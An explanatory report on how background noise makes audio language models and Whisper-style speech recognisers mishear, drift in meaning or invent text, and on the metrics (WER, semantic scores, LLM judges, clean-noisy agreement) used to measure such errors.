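# How background noise makes audio language models change or invent meaning

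## What is an audio language model, and what does noise do to its input?

An audio language model is a language model that takes in sound and generates text. Its audio encoder, a neural network, turns the sound into lists of numbers. Someone can give the model a recorded meeting and ask what the participants agreed, or ask it a question aloud. Developers already put such models into car assistants and meeting software, as *SEE* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out. Recordings from those places are rarely clean. The problem is awkward because noise often makes the answers worse while leaving them grammatical and specific. Researchers call it semantic drift when noise changes the meaning of the output, and hallucination when a model produces fluent text that the recording does not support. This report covers accidental noise from traffic, chatter or a cheap microphone, not sound crafted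 to deceive a model.

### From sound wave to text

When someone asks a four-second question aloud to Qwen2.5-Omni, an Alibaba model used in many noise experiments, a microphone measures the air pressure thousands of times a second. The list of measurements is called the waveform. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) gives a rate of 16,000 measurements per second, so the question becomes 64,000 numbers. A fixed calculation then turns the waveform into a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. The calculation splits the energy in a 25-millisecond window among 128 bands, then moves the window forward 10 milliseconds and repeats. Four seconds of sound give about 400 columns of 128 values.

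The encoder turns this grid into a shorter sequence of vectors, one for every 40 milliseconds, or about 100 for the question. Alibaba's team started from Whisper, a speech recogniser (a system that only transcribes speech), instead of training the encoder from scratch. An adapter, usually a small network, then converts the vectors into the format that the language model uses for text and often shortens the sequence as well. The adapter in *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) is a single small network whose output vectors each stand for 80 milliseconds of sound. The language model then processes the sound vectors in the same way as vectors for written words, as *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes for another model.

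Newer models keep this chain but compress the audio more. *FireRedAudio* (2026) reduces 100 spectrogram columns per second to 50 vectors per second inside the encoder and 12.5 after the adapter, so the four-second question becomes 50 vectors. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) uses one vector per 160 milliseconds, or 25 for the same question. A person speaking at 150 words a minute says ten words in those four seconds. One exception to this design is the model in *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026), which has no dedicated speech encoder, only light downsampling and a small projection in front of a frozen language model.

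Text comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Qwen2.5-Omni has a vocabulary of 151,643 of them. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, the software draws one, appends it to the text so far, and the calculation runs again. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *EchoDistill*, treat the probability of a whole answer as a product with one factor for every token in it. The factors all have the same form:

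$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{instruction},\; \text{sound vectors},\; \text{text so far})$$

Each new token depends on three things: the sound vectors that the encoder and adapter produce from the recording, the instruction, and the text produced so far. Background noise directly affects only the sound vectors. The instruction is unchanged, and the text so far is still ordinary, well-formed language, whether or not it is true.

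### The older design: a cascade

An alternative to an audio language model is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a text-only language model answers from it. The language model has no access to the recording, so tone of voice, emphasis and background sounds are lost unless the transcript mentions them. But a person can read the transcript and see where it went wrong.

Audio language models may work more like cascades internally than their design suggests. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared three open audio language models with cascades that paired Whisper with the same language model each one contains, so that any difference would come from how they handled sound. On a task of sorting news items by topic, one of the three, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its cascade. When both were wrong, they picked the same wrong label 96% of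 the time. Billa could also recover fragments of the transcript from Ultravox's internal states. Erasing the directions in those states that predict text brought accuracy to nearly zero, in Ultravox and in a second model. Erasing random directions did much less damage on the news task, but on emotion recognition both models lost more than half their accuracy. In one shared error, the word "mountie", meaning a Canadian police officer, came through as "Amante". Without that clue to Canada, both systems answered New York instead of Toronto.

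A cascade seems to be about as reliable as its speech recogniser. With background voices as loud as the speech, Billa found that a Whisper cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points of accuracy across three text-based tasks. The audio language models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of them, sentiment and commonsense questions. Billa credits Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied audio. The voices in these tests were synthetic and the only commercial model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the margin may not hold for current systems. An earlier result from *SLM* (2023) favours the end-to-end model. Replacing it with a cascade of the same speech and text components lowered French-to-English translation from 38 to 32 BLEU (a score for overlap with a reference translation), presumably because recognition errors passed into the translator.

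### Why weak evidence still gives fluent text

The probabilities over the vocabulary add up to one whatever the recording contains, so the model still predicts a next word when the sound vectors carry little information about it. The distribution then moves towards words that are likely given the instruction and the preceding text, which language models are very good at predicting.

A rough way to see the trade is Bayes' rule:

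$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{audio, context}) \;\propto\; P(\text{audio} \mid \text{word}) \times P(\text{word} \mid \text{context})$$

The network doesn't multiply these two terms as separate steps, but an example with invented numbers shows how noise shifts the balance between them. Suppose a speaker says "room fifty", and context alone makes "fifteen" four times as likely as "fifty". In a clean recording, the sound fits "fifty" a hundred times better, so "fifty" wins by 25 to 1. If noise covers the end of the word and the sound fits "fifty" only twice as well, "fifteen" wins by 2 to 1. The sentence reads just as smoothly, and the wrong number becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

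*Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) describes the same idea in terms of uncertainty. The language model has to use its knowledge of language to resolve whatever uncertainty the encoder leaves. This is an interpretation, but a comparison in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) fits it well. When 30% of the audio was masked, Wav2Vec2, a recogniser without a language model, mostly inserted phonetic garble. Whisper-small, which generates text token by token, inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in repetition loops, where the same phrase repeats many times. The two systems differ in more than their decoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the decoder's effect, but garble is roughly what one would expect from a system that relies on little besides the sound.

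A model can also respond fluently without inventing anything, for example by writing "I couldn't make that out." *HalluAudio* (2026) describes recordings with no intelligible speech for which many models wrote specific, well-formed transcripts, some of them long and off-topic, while others abstained. The paper's explanation is that training seldom includes examples where the right answer is that there is nothing to report. *Voxtral Realtime* has a placeholder token that lets the model put off writing while the acoustic evidence is insufficient, but only until a set delay runs out. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) calls the wider pattern, in which expectations about language outweigh the sound, "textual dominance."

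Luo and colleagues give two examples of a model misreporting noisy speech. In one recording, a man mentions a guest appearance on the show *Little Britain*, but the model, before any extra training, named *The Tonight Show Starring Jimmy Fallon*. In another, the speaker says there will never be peace in a certain area, but the model reported that the speaker believes peace will always be possible. Luo and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how common such errors are.

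### How loud is the noise?

The usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

Power here means the average of the squared waveform values. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise. At 0 dB the two have equal power, because the logarithm of one is zero. At -10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech, so its swings are larger than the speech's by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times as large.

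In each cell of the spectrogram, speech power and noise power add up, on average, and most models then take the logarithm. If the speech in a cell is 10 dB above the noise, the cell's value is 10.4 dB higher than it would be with noise alone. The difference is 3 dB when speech and noise have equal power, and only 0.4 dB when speech is 10 dB below the noise, which is small enough for ordinary fluctuations in the noise to hide easily. But the SNR of a recording is an average, and speech isn't spread evenly over the spectrogram. At an SNR of -10 dB, strong vowels can still be well above the noise while a quiet "f" or "s" disappears. So the model often gets only part of a word and can then output a plausible wrong one.

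Some tests vary the number of noises instead of the level. For *RSA-Bench*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RSA-Bench*, mixed one to four everyday sounds into each recording, looping short clips so that they cover all of it. Their method scales each sound to the average level of the speech. When noises are unrelated their powers simply add, since the cross terms cancel out over time, so *K* noises have *K* times the power of the speech:

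$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{K} = -10 \log_{10} K$$

For *K* from 1 to 4 this gives 0, -3, -4.8 and -6 dB. It would take ten noises to reach the -10 dB that Luo and colleagues use for their main tests. These values hold only if each noise is as loud as the speech, but the paper also says that it fixes the scaling factor at 1, which, taken literally, would leave every clip at its recorded level.

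### Kinds of noise and kinds of damage

Recordings with the same SNR can differ greatly in difficulty. Heavy rain is steady and covers all frequencies, much like white Gaussian noise, the artificial hiss used as a standard laboratory test. Typing is intermittent, so speech gets through between keystrokes. Competing voices occupy the same frequencies as the speaker and may contain words. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation for why models did best with classroom sounds such as typing and a ticking clock, and generally worst outdoors, where the mix included children playing. The outdoor mix also included birdsong, a stream and footsteps, so voices are a plausible cause of the poor results, but the test did not isolate their effect.

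All of these are additive noise, meaning sound on top of the recording. The original speech is still in the mixture, however deeply buried. Non-additive distortion changes the signal itself. Luo and colleagues test five families of it:

- Bandwidth restriction removes frequencies, as an old telephone line does.
- Filtering makes some frequencies louder and others quieter.
- Clipping cuts off the peaks of a signal that is too loud for the equipment.
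- Codec processing discards detail to make the file smaller.
- Reverberation smears each sound into the next through echoes.

An SNR figure doesn't describe such damage well, and subtracting an estimate of the noise cannot restore a frequency band that the device never recorded. Real recordings often have both kinds of damage. Even the *RSA-Bench* mixtures go through a final step that cuts off any value outside the permitted range, so the louder ones may contain some clipping.

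The recording device alone can affect how accurately a model transcribes speech. In *Revealing the Role of Audio Channels in ASR Performance Degradation*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Hakka speech that eight microphones had recorded simultaneously, and trained a separate copy of Whisper-small on each microphone's recordings. The webcam recordings produced the most errors whichever microphone had supplied the training data. A copy trained on a studio condenser microphone got 1.64% of characters wrong on that microphone and 4.40% on the webcam. A copy trained on the webcam's own recordings got 2.32% wrong on the webcam, still about twice its 1.14% on the condenser. Training on the webcam's recordings therefore reduced the errors but did not fully make up for the poorer signal. The devices also stood in different places, so the comparison does not separate the effect of hardware from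 that of position.

### Counting wrong words

For transcripts the standard score is the word error rate (WER). It compares the transcript with a correct one and counts the words substituted (*S*), deleted (*D*) and inserted (*I*), relative to the number of words (*N*) in the correct version:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose the speaker says "do not open the red valve" and the transcript is "do not open a valve". One word has changed and one is missing, so the WER is 2/6, or 33%. The transcript "do open the red valve" has a lower WER, 1/6 or 17%, though it reverses the instruction.

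Because insertions count, WER can exceed 100%. Zhang and colleagues measured 557% for Qwen3-Omni with four outdoor noises, against 1.72% on clean speech. Substitutions and deletions together can't exceed the number of words spoken, so the model must have inserted at least four and a half words per spoken word. Zhang and colleagues also saw models repeat a single word endlessly under extreme noise. Qwen3-Omni's encoder was trained on 20 million hours of audio, according to *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025).

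## How can one tell whether the meaning survived?

In the red-valve example, one wrong word in the transcript reversed an instruction. A transcript can also keep the meaning and still have a high word error rate (WER). Suppose the speaker in Luo and colleagues' example, who sees no chance of peace, says "there is never going to be peace over there" and the transcript has "always" in place of "never". One word in nine is wrong, so the WER is 11%. The transcript "there's never gonna be peace over there" keeps the meaning, but it counts as having two substitutions and two deletions under the standard method, for a WER of 44%, four times that of the transcript that reverses the statement.

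Character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters. The two transcripts score almost the same on it. The reversal takes 6 edits in 43 characters (14%) and the harmless version takes 7 (16%). Even so, readers' preferences follow CER more closely than WER. Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, showed 119 annotators a correct transcript with two machine versions, and asked which version better kept the meaning, read more fluently and was easier to understand. The annotators were unanimous on 48% of the 1,000 comparisons. In those, they chose the version with the lower CER 86% of the time and the version with the lower WER 75% of the time. The speech came from clean audiobook recordings, so the errors were probably milder than those that heavy noise causes.

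### Mishearing, drift, hallucination and loops

Researchers also disagree about which errors they want to count. Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, distinguish three kinds:

- A phonetic error, or mishearing, replaces words with others that sound similar. In their example, "millimeter roughly" became "miller made her roughly".
- An oscillation is a repetition loop. The speaker said "indeed ah" and the recogniser wrote "indeed" in the middle of a long string of "ay".
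- A hallucination is fluent and coherent but unrelated in meaning to the speech. A sentence about a Captain Lake who did not look like a London dandy came out as a passage about someone called Annabel.

Substituting "always" for "never" fits none of these. The two words sound nothing alike, and the rest of the sentence is too close to the original for the output to be unrelated. It is a clear case of semantic drift, which means a change in meaning, however the error arose. A mishearing can cause drift, as when "fifty" becomes "fifteen", or it can leave the meaning intact.

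Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, define hallucination more broadly, to include "meaningful contradictions" as well as invented content, so the reversed peace sentence would count. In one of their examples, the transcript keeps the first half of a doctor's advice but changes paracetamol to amoxicillin, and rest to immediate surgery. They class mishearings and loops separately as non-hallucination errors.

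Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, agree about mishearings, such as "this guy" for "the sky". But they count loops as hallucinations, and note that Frieske and Shi do not. The choice can change the measured hallucination rate several-fold. When they added sounds without speech before or after short spoken recordings, they automatically detected hallucinations in 21.1% of Whisper's transcripts. Loops appeared in 80.3% of those transcripts. If transcripts with loops were not counted as hallucinations, the rate would fall to about 4%.

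Much the same team later distinguished two kinds of loop in *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026). They hired annotators to mark every word or phrase that did not correspond phonetically to the recording. The annotators tagged repeated words "Looping" if the speaker had really said them and "Looping Hallucination" if the recogniser had invented them. Two annotators worked on each recording and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

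A definition based on sound can miss omissions that change the meaning. If a recogniser drops the "not" from "do not open the red valve", every word in the transcript still matches something in the recording, so no word counts as a hallucination. Under Atwany and colleagues' definition, the same transcript is a contradiction, although their instructions also list omissions among the non-hallucination errors. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

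### Normalised word error rate

The simplest improvement on WER is to remove differences that are only a matter of spelling. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, do this for medical recordings and call the result semantic WER, or semWER. They rewrite the correct transcript and the machine's version in a common form and then count as usual:

$$\text{semWER} = \frac{S' + D' + I'}{N'}$$

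The primes mark counts taken from the rewritten texts. For English, the rewriting turns numbers into words, expands contractions such as "it's", and spells out units and symbols. Further steps handle Indian scripts, because doctors in India often switch languages mid-sentence.

This kind of rewriting can remove many false alarms. Atwany and colleagues describe air-traffic recordings in which the speaker says "two three" and the recogniser writes "23". Whisper-large-v3 had a WER of 65.3% on that dataset, which they call artificially high. In the peace example, expanding "there's" lowers the harmless transcript's score from 44% to 22%. The reversed sentence stays at 11% because "always" is still one wrong word.

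Despite its name, semWER still counts word errors, and normalisation can make a serious error look smaller. Suppose a doctor says "give 150 mg" and the transcript reads "give 115 mg". One word in three is wrong, so the WER is 33%. Once the numbers are written as words, the only error is "fifteen" for "fifty" in a six-word sentence, and the score falls to 17%.

### Embedding similarity

A different approach compares whole sentences. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that sentences about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the vector **r** of the correct transcript and the vector **o** of the output:

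$$\cos(\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{o}) = \frac{\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{o}}{\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{o} \rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a cosine near 0 means the sentences have little in common. SemDist turns this cosine into a distance, while BERTScore compares the two texts token by token.

These scores match readers' preferences well. In *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation*, Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that when annotators unanimously preferred one version of a French transcript, SemDist with a good embedding model matched their preference 90% of the time, compared with 77% for CER and 63% for WER. The advantage is less certain in English, where Sharma and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between their best version of SemDist and plain CER.

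Frieske and Shi combine the cosine with two other scores to detect hallucinations automatically. A transcript counts as a hallucination if its WER is above 30, its cosine similarity to the correct text is below 0.2, and its perplexity is below 200. Perplexity measures how unlikely a language model finds a text *W* of *n* words:

$$\text{PPL}(W) = \left( \frac{1}{P(W)} \right)^{1/n}$$

Fluent text has low perplexity, so this last condition excludes incoherent text. They chose the thresholds based on where the errors clustered in their own data. The peace reversal fails the test because its WER is only 11%.

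It would almost certainly fail the cosine condition too, since embedding models are poor at registering negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about grants that says additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 between the two sentences. Negating one of them then raised the cosine to 0.98. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) reports the same pattern in a small test. Every model gave sentences paired with their negation or with an opposite a higher average similarity than pairs that experts had rated as nearly the same in meaning.

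*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points to the way people usually define similarity, which is mainly by topic. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" are both about the colour of a horse. Simple arithmetic probably contributes as well. Many sentence vectors are averages of the token vectors:

$$\mathbf{s} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{t}_i$$

If one of *n* token vectors changes and the others stay the same, their average moves by only 1/*n* of that change. In practice the other vectors shift a little too, because the model computes each of them in context, but a single "not" still tends to move the average less in a longer sentence.

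Embedding similarity is better at identifying output that is entirely off-topic, but even there its lead over simpler scores is small. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) used the *HALAS* labels to test how well various scores separate Whisper's hallucinated transcripts from the rest. BERTScore ranks a random hallucinated transcript as worse than a random other transcript 82.3% of the time, compared with 81.9% for CER. Many of the hallucinations in *HALAS* are short, and some appear in otherwise nearly perfect transcripts, with a WER as low as 6.25%.

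### Hallucination error rate and its judge

Atwany and colleagues introduced the hallucination error rate (HER) to count these errors directly:

$$\text{HER} = \frac{\text{examples that the judge labels as hallucinations}}{\text{all examples}}$$

The judge is GPT-4o mini, a language model that receives the correct transcript and the recogniser's output, but not the audio. It labels each example "Hallucination Error", "Non-Hallucination Error" or "No Error". HER counts each example once, whether the recogniser invented a phrase or a paragraph, so it ignores severity and, unlike WER, can't exceed 100%. WER can be high while HER is low if most of the errors are mishearings.

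To check the judge, the team collected 500 transcripts from several recognisers, and two people from a pool of 20 annotators labelled each one. The two people gave the same label 71% of the time. GPT-4o mini's label matched a human annotator's 60% of the time, and that of another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 59%. The two models gave the same label 78% of the time, which suggests that they share some labelling tendencies that people don't.

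These agreement rates are not corrected for matches that occur by chance. The sample also contains only transcripts with a WER above 60%, and the team shuffled 50 of them to create artificial hallucinations, which are presumably easy to recognise. A reversal like the one in the peace sentence, with a WER of 11%, could not have been in the sample. The check therefore provides little evidence about whether HER can detect the small, fluent changes of meaning that WER supposedly misses.

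The team also compared Frieske and Shi's three thresholds with the human labels and reported an agreement of 0.00. That figure is hard to interpret because, taken literally, it means that the thresholds and the annotator disagreed on every transcript, yet in one of the paper's examples they agree that there was no hallucination.

Jasiński and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they gave GPT-4o mini a similar task, with the correct transcript and an explanation of what counts as a hallucination, and compared its answers with the *HALAS* labels. The model found 62.6% of the hallucinations the annotators had marked (its recall), and 30.1% of the transcripts it flagged were hallucinations according to the annotators (its precision). Gemini 2.0 Flash had a recall of 35.7% and a precision of 50.0%.

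These two numbers determine how far a measured hallucination rate will be from the annotators' rate:

$$\frac{\text{rate measured by the judge}}{\text{rate according to annotators}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

As a judge, GPT-4o mini would flag about 2.1 times as many hallucinations as the annotators found, while Gemini 2.0 Flash would flag about 0.7 times as many. For the same transcripts, the measured hallucination rate would be almost three times as high with GPT-4o mini as the judge as with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

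Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions. The *HALAS* annotators listened to the recordings and marked even an invented "okay" or "thank you", which a judge looking for changes in meaning could reasonably ignore. A judge that receives only text also has to infer what the audio sounded like. Atwany and colleagues list "What about Erasmus?" as a hallucination for "probably i i had asthma", but "Erasmus" sounds somewhat like "asthma", and a listener might call it a mishearing.

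Jasiński and colleagues raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from about 41% to 58.7% by switching to the newer Gemini 3.0 Flash, giving it a list of phrases that Whisper often invents, and adding ten labelled examples. A small conventional classifier that used WER, BERTScore and similar scores did slightly better, at 62.8%. About 12% of the hallucinations escaped every type of detector they compared, and nearly all of these were single words such as "was" or "the".

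Other researchers don't use a judge. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) counts an output as a hallucination when its WER and a separate semantic score add up to more than 0.7. A transcript with a WER of 75% counts as a hallucination even if its semantic score is zero. The peace reversal would need a semantic score of at least 0.59 to count as one.

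### Asking a language model whether the meaning is the same

A judge can also answer a simpler question, namely whether two texts mean the same thing. This avoids the argument over what a hallucination is. The error rate is then the share of transcripts that fail:

$$\text{semantic error rate} = \frac{\text{transcripts that the judge finds different in meaning}}{\text{all transcripts}}$$

A competent language model judge should be able to tell "always" from "never". *Interactive ASR* (2026) tested such a judge on 120 pairs of transcripts, which 28 people also rated. The judge's verdicts correlated at 0.83 with the average human rating, slightly above the average of 0.81 for individual experts. The model had initially judged half of the pairs equivalent and half not, a mix that real transcripts may not have. *WAXAL* (2026), a collection of speech in African languages, reports a correlation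 of 0.71 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and native speakers of Akan and Amharic, on 99 samples.

The choice of judge matters a great deal. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues had language models choose the better of two French transcripts. When the human annotators were unanimous, GPT-4.1 matched their choice 94% of the time, more often than any embedding score did. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model tested, matched it 50% of the time, the level of chance. GPT-4.1's agreement with the annotators fell to 79% when comparisons on which they disagreed were included.

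They also had models sort single transcripts into four classes, from "identical" to "incomprehensible". The labels are easy to read, and the class for partly altered meaning is useful for detecting drift. But nobody had labelled the data with these classes, so they could only compare the models' choices with SemDist. That comparison can't show whether the models judge negation correctly, because embedding scores are weakest on negation.

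A judge's verdict may also depend on which text comes first, or change when the same question is repeated. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) deals with this by swapping the order and combining several rounds. Repetition doesn't help when the "correct" transcript is wrong, because the judge will then count an accurate transcript as an error. The *HALAS* annotators often found mistakes in the transcripts that came with their recordings, and the team had to recheck every transcript.

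### Noisy-input accuracy

An audio language model often answers a question about a recording instead of transcribing it, and then there may be no correct wording to compare with. Many tests use multiple-choice questions to get around this. Luo and colleagues define noisy-input accuracy as the share of *N* questions for which the model's answer to the noisy recording, $\hat{y}_i^{\text{noisy}}$, is the correct answer $y_i^{*}$:

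$$\text{Acc}_{\text{noisy}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[ \hat{y}_i^{\text{noisy}} = y_i^{*} \right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero if it is false. An answer that the software can't read counts as wrong.

This is the only measure here that directly shows whether the model got the right answer from noisy audio, but it has limits. With four options, blind guessing gets 25%, and a model can do better than that if a question's wording gives the answer away. The measure also misses drift unless it leads the model to a different option. For example, a model that mistakes "never going to be peace" for "always going to be peace" may still correctly answer a question about where the speaker is.

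Extracting the model's chosen option from its answer can also introduce errors. In *SEE*, Zhang and colleagues tell the model to output only one letter, then search its output for a letter. Their published search pattern matches any letter of the alphabet, so if a model ignores the instruction and starts with "A man is speaking", the software could record that as option A.

Open questions again require a judge. In Luo and colleagues' peace example, the model answered in its own words, and even a correct answer worded differently from the reference would have a high word error rate.

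### Clean-noisy agreement

Clean-noisy agreement leaves out the correct answer altogether. It compares the model's answer to the noisy recording with its answer to the clean one. Papers call it Generation Success Rate, or GSR, and Luo and colleagues define it as follows:

$$\text{GSR} = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{i \in V} \mathbb{1}\left[ \hat{y}_i^{\text{noisy}} = \hat{y}_i^{\text{clean}} \right]$$

*V* is the set of questions for which both answers are readable. The measure is easy to apply because it needs no answer key, and it shows how much the noise changes the model's behaviour. But Luo and colleagues warn that the two answers may agree even when both are wrong. A model that ignored the recording and always chose option A would score 100%.

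An example with invented numbers shows how far agreement and accuracy can diverge. Two models answer the same 100 questions, each with clean and with noisy audio:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both recordings | 38 | 58 |
| Same wrong answer on both | 52 | 12 |
| Right on clean, wrong on noisy | 6 | 20 |
| Wrong on clean, right on noisy | 2 | 2 |
| Two different wrong answers | 2 | 8 |
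| **Clean accuracy** | 44% | 78% |
| **Noisy-input accuracy** | 40% | 60% |
| **Clean-noisy agreement** | 90% | 70% |

Model A gets 60 of the 100 noisy questions wrong, and on 52 of those it made the same mistake without noise. Agreement counts those repeated mistakes in its favor, so model A looks much more robust than model B by that measure, at 90% against 70%. Model B is the better choice for anyone who needs correct answers from noisy recordings.

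Agreement does put a limit on how much accuracy noise can cost. Accuracy can only change on questions where the answer changes, so if all answers are readable:

$$\left| \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{noisy}} \right| \le 1 - \text{GSR}$$

With 90% agreement, accuracy on noisy input must be within 10 points of accuracy on clean input, but GSR doesn't show whether the clean accuracy was high. On music questions at -10 dB, for example, Luo and colleagues measured 85% agreement for the model MiniCPM-o, which got only 64% of the noisy questions right. Some remedies raise agreement much more than accuracy, so a higher GSR alone is weak evidence that a remedy works.

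Excluding unreadable answers can also inflate the score. Suppose noise makes 20 of 100 answers unreadable and 64 of the other 80 match the answers to the clean audio. GSR is then 64/80, or 80%, although only 64 of the 100 questions got the same answer with and without noise.

The two main papers that use GSR describe it differently. Luo and colleagues present it as agreement between a model's answers with clean and noisy audio. In *SEE*, Zhang and colleagues call it "noisy sample accuracy relative to clean inputs", which sounds like one accuracy divided by the other. If a model is right about 50 of 100 questions with clean audio, and about only the other 50 with noisy audio, the accuracy ratio is 100% but the agreement is zero. Zhang and colleagues also say they measure deviation from the clean output "rather than ground-truth accuracy", so they most likely mean agreement. In that case, the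 strong correlation they report between GSR and Signal Embedding Energy, their measure of noise inside the model, concerns how stable the answers are, not whether they are correct.

Luo and colleagues use a second agreement score, called "Noisy", which compares a model's answers on noisy audio after a remedy with the original model's answers on clean audio. An improvement can lower this score, because a right answer on noisy audio counts as disagreement if the original model was wrong on clean audio.

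### Share of the gap closed

To judge a remedy, one can ask how much of the accuracy lost to noise it wins back. Luo and colleagues divide the gain in noisy-input accuracy by the original model's gap between clean and noisy audio:

$$\text{Gap closed} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{noisy}}^{\text{after}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{noisy}}^{\text{before}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}^{\text{before}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{noisy}}^{\text{before}}} \times 100\%$$

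If a remedy raises model B's accuracy on noisy audio from 60% to 66%, it closes 6 points of the 18-point gap between clean and noisy audio, or 33%. Unlike the plain difference in accuracy, this percentage shows how much of the accuracy lost to noise the remedy recovers.

The percentage becomes unreliable when the gap is small. Model A loses only 4 points to noise, so two more correct answers would close 50% of its gap. That looks better than model B's result, though B gained three times as many correct answers and A still gets 58 questions wrong. The formula also uses only the clean accuracy from before the remedy, so a method that improved noisy answers but made clean ones worse would get the same score as one that did no harm. Readers therefore also need to check the change in clean accuracy, which Luo and colleagues list separately.

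## Why do speech recognisers write words that nobody said?

When a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty, so any word in the output is invented rather than misheard. Researchers have tested speech recognisers on many such recordings, and the results are the clearest evidence of where invented text comes from. Most of this evidence concerns Whisper, which generates text in much the same way as audio language models do.

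### Text from recordings without speech

Barański and colleagues ran Whisper-large-v3 on 301,317 sound files without speech. Most came from AudioSet, a collection of short YouTube clips. The team removed every file whose labels suggested speech, human voices, singing or music, and added 9,301 files of silence and artificial noise. Whisper wrote words or numbers for 121,378 of the files (40.3%).

"Thank you" made up 24.8% of Whisper's hallucinations, and "thanks for watching" another 10.3%. Whisper produced 41,231 different texts, but the 1,270 that appeared more than once accounted for 67% of the hallucinations. About 9% of the hallucinations contained a repetition loop, and a few hallucinations were abusive.

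The kind of sound made surprisingly little difference. Across 8,272 ten-second clips, the rate ranged from 31% for background environments to 49% for sounds with no clear source. Animal noises led to the most loops, perhaps because Whisper sometimes writes them out as "woof" or "meow".

### Subtitles and the 30-second window

Common invented phrases include "Thanks for watching", which people say at the end of online videos, and "subtitles by the amara org community", a credit from a subtitling site. Subtitle files often show lines like these while music plays or nobody is talking. OpenAI trained Whisper on audio and text from the web, so the training data probably included many stretches without speech that had a closing line as their transcript. Barański and colleagues also point to video transcripts as a strong factor. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, lists the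 Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching" among the phrases that keep turning up over audio that contains neither.

The length of a recording also affects what Whisper writes. Whisper works on 30 seconds of audio at a time and pads anything shorter with silence. Barański and colleagues cropped or joined 200 of their files to set lengths. Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of them at 1 second, 11.6% at 10, 27.4% at 20 and 62.3% at 30. At 1 and 30 seconds, about 84% of the outputs were among the 30 most common phrases, compared with about 47% at the lengths in between. Changing the length of a sound usually changed the text Whisper produced.

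These percentages don't carry over to other audio. The 8,272 ten-second clips in the other test averaged 41%, compared with 11.6% here. The dip in the middle is also hard to explain. Barański and colleagues suspect that the cause is the extra rules Whisper's software applies to recordings longer than 30 seconds. But those rules can't explain the result at one second, and a clip of exactly 30 seconds should fit into one window and so not need them. Both extremes may resemble the end of a video, with either a brief sound followed by silence or half a minute of unbroken music. This is a guess, but it would fit the stock phrases.

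Stretches without speech also cause hallucinations in recordings that contain speech. The team added sounds around the speech in 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly, which were about ten seconds long on average. The SNR was 9 dB, so the sounds had about an eighth of the speech's power. The share of transcripts with a detected hallucination rose from 0.3% with one second of added sound to 44.5% with 30 seconds. Running noise underneath the speech as well raised that only to 46.1%. Adding pure silence caused hallucinations almost as often as adding sound, in 17.1% of transcripts across all lengths compared with 21.1% for sound. At this mild noise level, the stretches without speech seem to matter far more than noise on top of the words.

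### Why published rates range from 21% to 100%

Zolkepli tested the same Whisper-large-v3 and got much higher rates. The model wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. If a lone full stop counts as output, the rate is 100% in all three groups. Yet *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports a rate of only 21.35% on sounds from FSD50K, the source of Zolkepli's 1,168 clips.

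A filter probably explains most of the difference. Whisper estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech, and the standard software can discard the text if that probability is high. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala kept this filter on, with a threshold of 0.6. Zolkepli apparently ran the model without it, and notes that vLLM, which many companies use to run models, has no such setting. So rates in real products could be closer to 90% than to 21%.

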